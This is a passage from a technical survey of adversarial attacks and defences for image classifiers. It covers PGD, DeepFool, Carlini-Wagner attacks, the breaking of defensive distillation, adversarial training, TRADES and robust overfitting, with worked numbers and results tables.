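| 2 | (0.80, −0.10) | +, − | 0.94 |
| 3 | (1.00, −0.35) | +, − | 1.70 |
| 4 | (1.00, −0.60) | +, − | 2.20 |
| 5 | (1.00, −0.85) | +, − | 2.70 |
| 6 | (1.00, −1.00) | +, − | 3.00 |

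The first step moves a above 1/3 while b stays below it. After that, the two gradient components have opposite signs, so a and b move apart until the projection stops them at the edge.

An attack can still get stuck after a random start. From (0.1, 0.12) it moves to (0.35, 0.37) and straight back, and about 12% of starting points in the square get stuck this way. Steps of 0.1 reduce that share to about 5%. Keeping the larger steps but running the attack twice from independent starts reduces the chance that both runs get stuck to about 1.4%.

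### Steps and restarts in practice

If the steps are too large, the attack jumps back and forth over the point it is looking for. If they are too small or too few, it can't cross the ball. From a random start, a value may have to travel as far as 2ε. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 levels when they needed the attack for training, which covers 14 of the 16 levels, and 20 such steps for their hardest test. (The later attack suite AutoAttack sets the step size automatically.)

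They also measured the effect of extra computation. The table gives the accuracy of an MNIST network they trained on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

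On CIFAR-10, the corresponding network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Accuracy on MNIST was still falling at the largest amount of computation tested, so 89.3% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The benefit of restarts depends on the shape of the loss. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a run succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, the set of points from which the steps lead to that example. Twenty independent starts all miss the basins 12% of the time if the basins fill 10% of the ball, and 82% of the time if they fill 1%.

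### Searching for the smallest change

PGD searches for the perturbation that gives the highest loss within a fixed budget. Other attacks, like the one Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. A single run of such an attack gives an estimate of robust accuracy for every budget.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier with two classes, whose score f(x) = w·x + b is zero on the boundary between them. The shortest way to the boundary is at right angles to it:

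r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖_2².

If the score is 2 and w = (3, 4), then r = (−0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current point, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each other class and steps toward the nearest. Finally, it lengthens the total change by 2%, because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary.

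On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool change was 0.19% as long as the image, against 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM is not designed for l_2 and used the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The method of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two methods' changes were about equally long (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image instead of more than 50.

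DeepFool is greedy and doesn't guarantee the minimum. Carlini and Wagner found much smaller changes by minimising

‖δ‖_2² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is now a penalty that is zero or less only when the network gives the target label t. They tried seven penalties and preferred one based on the logits Z:

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t, 0).

This margin loss is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target class's score. Once the target has the highest score, the loss is zero and the optimiser only has to shrink δ. Replacing the final 0 with −κ makes the optimiser continue until the target's score is higher than every other by κ, which produces adversarial examples that transfer better to other networks.

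The constant c balances the two terms. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. No single c works well for penalties based on the target's probability, because that probability is almost flat near the original image. They measured an average gradient of 2^−20 there, compared with 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large near the boundary. With random targets on MNIST, three of the probability-based penalties succeeded on only 44 to 55% of images. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but with an average l_2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss.

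The pixel range needs separate treatment, because clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write the altered image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimise over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any w gives legal pixel values. This change of variables is a convenience more than a source of strength: with the margin loss, plain clipping gave an average change of 3.41.

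For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, their attack made an average l_2 change of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. The improvement in l_infinity was much smaller. For a random target, their attack needed an average change of 0.013, and the basic iterative method needed 0.014.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner developed these attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence proposed by Papernot and colleagues. The defender trains a network that divides its logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. The defender then uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, and runs the second network with T = 1. In the original tests, distillation cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*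 (July 2016) that the defence also stopped FGSM.

The defence worked because of a numerical accident. Training at T = 100 makes the network produce logits about 100 times as large, to make up for the division by T. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 482, against 5.8 without distillation. When T returns to 1, the softmax receives these logits without dividing them. If one logit leads by 5, the other class still has a probability of about 0.007, and the gradient is usable. If it leads by 500, that probability is about 10^−217, which a 32-bit number can only store as zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it cannot move from its starting point.

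The attacker only needs to undo the scaling. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached the chosen target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The margin loss avoids the problem because it never uses the softmax. With it, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image in all three norms they tried.

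They concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. Their results show a little more protection than that, since the average l_2 change for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but far less than the near-immunity found in the first tests. They could not explain why FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T.

### Is PGD the strongest gradient attack?

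The failure of distillation shows that a weak attack can make a defence look much more robust than it is, and PGD might have the same problem. The loss of a neural network can have many local maxima inside the ball, and gradient steps only reach a nearby one. To study this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising.

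The runs ended at many different places. The angles between the changes they found were close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space, and the changes were about as far apart as random points in the ball. Some pointed against the gradient at the original image, so no single step along that gradient could have found them. Yet the final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Similarly, the two maxima in the two-value example lie at opposite corners but both have a loss of 3.

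From this Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands every such attack. In further support, their PGD-trained networks also resisted other attacks. On MNIST, for example, 40 steps on Carlini and Wagner's loss left accuracy at 94.0%, slightly above the 93.2% for ordinary PGD.

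The clustering shows that PGD runs reach similar loss values, but they could all still miss the worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. Checking for them requires a method that doesn't depend on gradients, and such methods exist for small networks.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the verification program Reluplex to find the smallest input changes that would make an MNIST network with 72 hidden neurons misclassify. On average, the Carlini-Wagner attack came within about 12% of the optimum in l_infinity, which they took as support for the conjecture. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than the change the attack found. There, the gradient had first led away from the best example, and taking random steps before the descent did not help much.

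Tjeng and colleagues tested PGD against an exact solver, which searches through the linear regions of a ReLU network and either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. They used MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs, each trained for its own l_infinity budget by a method other than PGD training. The last column below leaves out images that the network misclassified without an attack.

| ε | Clean error | Error found by PGD | True error under attack | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
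|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD most often failed to find an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball, where the basins are presumably small. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from one random start per image, and restarts would probably have found some of the missed examples. They also note that a defender could exploit this weakness by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the ball.

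The conjecture therefore looks like a fair rule of thumb for l_infinity and small budgets, but not a guarantee. It does not cover attacks that don't use gradients, and it does not extend to every kind of change to the input, since gradient search does poorly on rotations, for example.

### Why l_1 and l_0 need different attacks

The steepest l_1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, so 100 such steps can change at most 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh showed in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that this version of PGD is very inefficient. Their alternative, SLIDE, changes a fixed share of the values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients.

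In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) give a reason why spreading the step works. The usual l_1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, but no value can change by more than 1, so the best step has to change several values. For an image with random pixel values, this step changes more than 24 values on average.

The pixel range also complicates the projection. Suppose an image has values (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.5, and a step proposes the change (0.6, 0.4). Projection onto the l_1 ball subtracts the same amount from each change, here 0.25, and gives (0.35, 0.15). But the first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.15), which uses only half the budget. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.4), which uses all of it. Earlier attacks projected and then clipped, so they could not reach parts of the allowed set. Croce and Hein's attack, l_1-APGD, projects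 exactly and starts with steps that change a fifth of the values, then changes fewer. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for l_2 robustness, it reduced accuracy to 27.1% in 100 steps, against 32.3% for SLIDE.

Attacks in l_1 tend to produce a few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026) tested whether such large changes are necessary in *How Much Do l_1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They kept the l_1 budget, 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any single value. They ran three attacks on six ordinary networks. In all 18 combinations of attack and network, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. With l_1-APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%, although using the full budget under that cap means changing at least 1,275 values.

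The attack has to stay within the cap at every step. With a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, l_1-APGD succeeded on 92% of images, but running it uncapped and clipping the result afterwards reduced this to 47%. For FMN, an attack that minimises the size of the change, the figures were 92% and 4%. Clipping at the end removes part of the change, and the attack cannot compensate by changing the image more elsewhere.

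A single run of a strong gradient attack in l_1 can fall well short of the worst case, which bears on the conjecture about PGD. On a vision transformer, l_1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. A cap only removes allowed perturbations, so it can't make the best possible attack stronger. The uncapped search had therefore missed many adversarial examples. On the ResNet-50, five runs instead of one reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

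Networks trained to resist attacks gave mixed results. For two networks trained against l_infinity changes, no cap that Shirian and colleagues tried preserved 95% of l_1-APGD's success. This makes sense because such training protects against small changes everywhere, so an attack does better by making large changes to a few values. However, with a cap of 4/255, SLIDE kept its full success against one of the two networks.

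The set of changes within an l_0 budget of k pixels is not convex, because the midpoint between changes to two different single pixels alters both. The l_0 norm also has no useful gradient, and *SparseFool* (2018) notes that minimising it is NP-hard. PGD can still project by keeping the k largest changes and resetting the rest to zero. But since this happens after every step, an unselected pixel must overtake a selected one in a single step, so the attack easily gets stuck with the pixels it chose early. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes plain PGD as sub-optimal in this setting.

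The l_1 ball is the closest convex substitute for the l_0 ball, but it also contains small changes spread over many values, and *Sparse-PGD* (2024) notes that l_1 attacks find such changes. Attacks designed for l_0 therefore choose the pixels explicitly. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, starts with no pixels and adds the most influential ones. Carlini and Wagner instead run their l_2 attack on all pixels, freeze the pixel that contributed least, and repeat until the attack fails. For random targets on MNIST, their attack changed 16 pixels on average, while JSMA changed at least 45. On ImageNet, where JSMA was too computationally demanding to run, their attack changed 410 of the 89,401 pixels.

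## Adversarial training against projected gradient descent

An attack that reliably finds adversarial examples can also supply training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014, but networks trained that way later failed against multi-step attacks. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead, and their networks kept much of their accuracy under every attack the researchers tried.

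### The min-max objective

The weights θ should make the loss small even after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

If the inner maximum, which is the largest cross-entropy loss in the ball around an image, is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball. No allowed change can then alter the predicted label, so the ball contains no adversarial examples.

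Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for large networks, so adversarial training puts PGD in its place:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, start from a random point in the norm ball and run N steps of PGD against the current weights.
3. Hold the resulting changes fixed and compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights.
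4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.
5. Go on to the next batch, for many passes (epochs) through the training set.

The attack has to run again in every epoch, because the weights have changed and old adversarial examples may no longer fool the network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each epoch, since it starts from a new random point in the next epoch.

### Danskin's theorem

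The third step treats δ as a constant, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, says when this is legitimate. Write φ(θ) for the largest loss in the ball around one image. Suppose that the ball is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes in a direction h is

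φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximisers δ* of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

If there is only one maximiser, the gradient of φ is the gradient of L at that maximiser. A small change in the weights may shift the worst δ slightly, but near a maximum this shift has almost no effect on the loss.

Neural networks break the assumptions of Danskin's theorem because ReLUs and max-pooling units have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that these kinks occupy zero volume, so training practically never lands on one. PGD also finds only local maxima, so they apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the true one. The update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example, though not necessarily at the worst one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to inexact maximisers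 and relies instead on the method's good results.

Another problem arises when several perturbations tie for the largest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers φ, provided the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Cevher gives a short counterexample in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be xδ, where x is now a single weight and δ lies between −1 and 1. The largest loss, φ, is then |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. The update therefore makes x negative, and |x| rises. Mądry and colleagues had shown that φ rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink such as x = 0 it can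 rise in both directions.

In that example the weight was already at its best value, but the same thing can happen when the weights can still be improved. Suppose two adversarial examples of an image tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Training on the first moves the weights along (−2, −1). The first loss falls at a rate of 5 while the second rises at a rate of 1, so the worst-case loss goes up. Moving along (0, −1) would have lowered both losses.

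Exact ties are presumably rare in real networks, but PGD runs from different starts end far apart with almost the same loss, so an update of ordinary size could lower one maximum while raising another. Latorre and colleagues built a method that looks for a true descent direction, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than ordinary PGD training early on. Yet PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations), which they say current theory cannot explain. The case for PGD training is therefore mostly empirical and rests on the steady fall in loss on adversarial examples throughout training.

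### The results of 2017

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack in the previous section. The same architecture trained on unaltered digits was slightly more accurate on clean images (99.2% against 98.8%), but FGSM alone cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

CIFAR-10 was harder. The table gives accuracies at ε = 8/255 for a residual network (a standard design with shortcut connections between layers) and for a version with layers ten times as wide.

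| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

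PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the strongest attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Attacks made without access to the weights were less effective. The robust network's accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made on an independently trained copy of it, and 86.0% on those made on a normally trained network.

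The researchers inspected the MNIST network, which was small enough to examine directly, and found that it had learned a defence specific to the test. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs max(αx − β, 0) for each pixel value x, which is zero for every dark pixel and stays zero under small changes. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so these thresholds remove most of the effect of a change of 0.3. The network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε went beyond 0.3. Thresholding cannot be the whole defence, because when the researchers built these features into networks by hand and trained without adversarial examples, a simple PGD attack fooled the networks on every test image.

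### Network size

A classifier that must give the same answer everywhere in the ball around each image needs a more complicated decision boundary than one that only has to classify the images themselves correctly. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 13 points for the narrow network and 8 points for the wide one, which was also more robust.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network, with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits when trained on unaltered images, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 whatever the attacker does, so training favours ignoring the input when a small network cannot reach a lower worst-case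 loss by using it. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

### Why training on FGSM examples fails

The FGSM-trained networks in the table classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, but classified no PGD examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbations, and these are so restricted that a network can learn to recognise them and infer the label from them. The problem fades at small budgets, because the loss is close to linear within the ball and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

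A defence tested only with FGSM can therefore look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, although an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey.

A network trained on FGSM examples can be fairly robust for a while, then fall to zero accuracy under PGD within an epoch or two, even on the training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5% on average.

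They also measured the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. FGSM finds the worst case if the gradient is the same throughout the ball, but at the collapse the two gradients abruptly stopped aligning. FGSM training only penalises loss at one corner of the ball, so the network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface until the loss is low at that corner. The two-value loss a + b − 3ab in the previous section has this shape, with a low loss at the corner FGSM steps to and a high loss at the neighbouring corners.

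### Single-step training with a random start

Wong and colleagues found that a small change to the method could prevent the collapse. They start from a random point in the ball, take one FGSM step of size 1.25ε and project back onto the ball. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, measured with 50 steps of PGD from 10 starts. All the runs use the same techniques for fast training.

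| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

"Fast is better than free" concluded that single-step training is as effective as PGD training. Its accuracy under attack matches the 45.8% reported for PGD training in 2017, but PGD training with the same modern techniques was more than 4 points better. The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues confirmed the robustness of small MNIST networks, proving 96.8% of test images safe at ε = 0.1 after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

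Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by varying the size of the changes. Plain FGSM moves nearly every value by exactly ε, so a network trained on it might become robust only to changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with 10-step PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner of the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the lack of variety did not explain FGSM's weakness.

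They attribute the benefit of a random start to the smaller changes it produces. With a step of 10/255, some of the movement only undoes the random start and the projection cuts off some more, so the typical change per value is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. They then trained using plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start, and reached 45.4%, practically the same as the 45.6% with a random start. A full step of 8/255 gave 36.4%, even though they stopped all three runs before any collapse.

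The random start only raised the largest budget at which single-step training worked, from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was again zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at the image and at a random point in the ball point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets too, and brought single-step training close to training with 10-step PGD.

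### Computing cost

Ordinary training computes one gradient per image in each epoch. Training with N steps of PGD computes N for the attack and one for the weights, so the 7-step version needs about eight times as much computation, and single-step training needs twice as much. "Free" adversarial training, by Shafahi and colleagues, uses the same batch several times in a row and gets the gradients for the image and the weights from a single computation, so an epoch takes about as much computation as in ordinary training. Wong and colleagues' timings on one graphics card fit this count well, at 105 seconds per epoch for 7-step PGD, 25 for the single-step method and 13 for the free one.

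The number of epochs matters as much. Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 recipe took 83 hours on that card. With a better schedule for the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and lower numerical precision, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes, and single-step training reached it in 6. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, single-step training took 12 hours on four cards and free training took 52, and both reached about 43% robust accuracy.

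### TRADES

PGD training gives the defender no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a model can fail in two ways under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. A model with 92% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 8% and a boundary error of 42%.

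Their method, TRADES, has one term for each. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), which writes β for the weight of the second term, it minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of KL(F(x + δ) ‖ F(x)).

F(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), which is zero when the two vectors are equal and grows as they become more different. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β and note that the two vectors can be swapped. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the answer within the ball, whether or not the answer was right. This second term does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

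Training follows the same loop as before, except that PGD now maximises the divergence. PGD has to start slightly away from the original image, because the divergence is at its minimum at the original image and its gradient is zero.

With β = 0, the method is ordinary training. As β grows, the second term dominates, and in the limit the best classifier makes the same prediction for every image. The table shows results for values of β between these extremes, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

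| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes at lower values of the parameter. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the same increase from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the trade-off depends heavily on the dataset.

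Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with points on a line whose true class switches every ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both. The example is a little unfair because the true class changes within the perturbation budget, which the norm bound is meant to prevent. The earlier example, with one strong feature and many weak ones, produces a trade-off without this problem.

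With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The model that Mądry and colleagues released scored 47.0% under the same attack, so TRADES looked like a large improvement over plain PGD training.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Much of that improvement depended on when training stopped. In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images usually improves or at least holds steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training this long is harmful in adversarial training. When they repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then declined to 48.6%, while the loss on adversarial training examples kept falling. They call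 this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255, l_infinity | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l_infinity | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255, l_2 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255, l_infinity | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, l_infinity | 37.3% | 14.5% |

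Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting. It happens suddenly, mainly in single-step training, and leaves the network unable to resist attacks even on its training images. Robust overfitting develops gradually and also occurs with PGD. The network keeps becoming more robust on the training images while its robustness on new images declines.

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to keep the weights from the best epoch. With the architecture and 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, plain PGD training stopped early reached 57.7% accuracy under attack, slightly above the published figure for TRADES. TRADES also overfitted when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, and its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The published comparison was between an early-stopped TRADES model and the model released by Mądry and colleagues, so most of the apparent ten-point gain came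 from early stopping.

Choosing the best epoch by its test accuracy uses the test set to select the model. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. On a smaller network, this gave a test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the best epoch on the test set, so the peak was not due to chance.

Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. When training ran to the end, penalties on large weights gave a robust accuracy of 44.8% to 47.0%, hiding random patches of the images gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly smoothed the accuracy curve but lowered its peak. Wider networks were more robust but also lost accuracy late in training. Only adding training images clearly beat early stopping alone. Combining early stopping with half a million extra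 images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

### Why adversarial training overfits

Researchers have not agreed on a cause. An obvious candidate is a shortage of data, and the benefit of extra images supports it.

Cevher argues that the attack is partly responsible for robust overfitting. Classification error is hard to optimise, so both attacker and defender use cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on it. This works for the defender, because lowering the bound also limits the error, but not for the attacker, because raising the bound need not raise the error. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, and another gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second fools the model. The alternative is to attack each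 wrong class separately, maximising its score minus the correct class's score, and to train on the attack with the largest difference. In Cevher's learning curves for 10-step attacks, this training showed no robust overfitting. If that result holds more widely, scarce data cannot be the whole explanation. The method needs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 instead of one.

Recent theory mostly studies simpler models. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2025), Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues derived exact formulas for linear classifiers in the limit where the numbers of examples and input values grow in a fixed ratio. The formulas show how the result depends on how the attack's directions align with those of the data.

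More and colleagues (2026) prove that fitting noisy labels too well forces a gap between robust performance on training and test data. They use the squared loss and assume that the labels contain random noise of variance σ². No model can have an expected test loss below σ². Suppose a model's average loss on the unaltered training data is R, and its output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. An attacker with an l_2 budget of ρ can then raise the training loss only to (√R + Lρ)², so the gap is at least

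σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the robust training loss is at most 0.0225 and the gap is at least 0.0175. The result explains why a low robust training loss is a poor guide to the test loss, but not why test accuracy declines in adversarial training in particular, since the lower bound on the gap is largest in ordinary training, where ρ = 0.

Overfitting can also be harmless. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified transformer on artificial images made of several patches. One patch holds a fixed signal μ for the image's class, and the rest hold random noise. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the number of training images, the network can fit its adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones. For an l_2 budget of τ per patch,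 they bound the robust test error by

exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖_2)²),

where d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. The budget enters through its size relative to the signal. If the bound is one in a hundred million without an attack, a budget of half the signal's length raises it to one in a hundred.

The budget also changes what the network learns. With a small budget, training proceeds much as it would on clean images. With a moderate budget, the attack cancels the updates that would teach the network which patch to attend to. The network then weights all patches equally and behaves like a linear model, which needs a stronger signal or more data. With a large budget, the guarantee fails. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet agreed with the predicted conditions. On this account, the harmful overfitting that Rice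 and colleagues saw would come from a signal too weak for the budget and the number of images. However, real photographs have no single fixed signal per class, so nobody can measure the ratio directly from a dataset.

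## Defences that only made the gradient useless

Measured robust accuracy is the share of images on which an attack failed. A defence can raise it by removing adversarial examples from the norm ball, or by leaving them there and preventing the attack from finding them. Defensive distillation hid them by accident, and networks trained on FGSM examples learn to hide them. Most of the new defences at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 also hid adversarial examples instead of removing them.

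### How rounding hides adversarial examples

A defender could protect the linear cat classifier from the discussion of FGSM, which has 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and faces attacks with a budget of 8/255, by first rounding every pixel value to the nearest of the 256 levels used in image files. Ordinary images already have such values, so clean accuracy stays the same. But the graph of the rounding function is a staircase, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the classifier's gradient by this slope and returns 3,072 zeros, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. PGD adds only its random starting noise, which typically moves the score by about 0.01.

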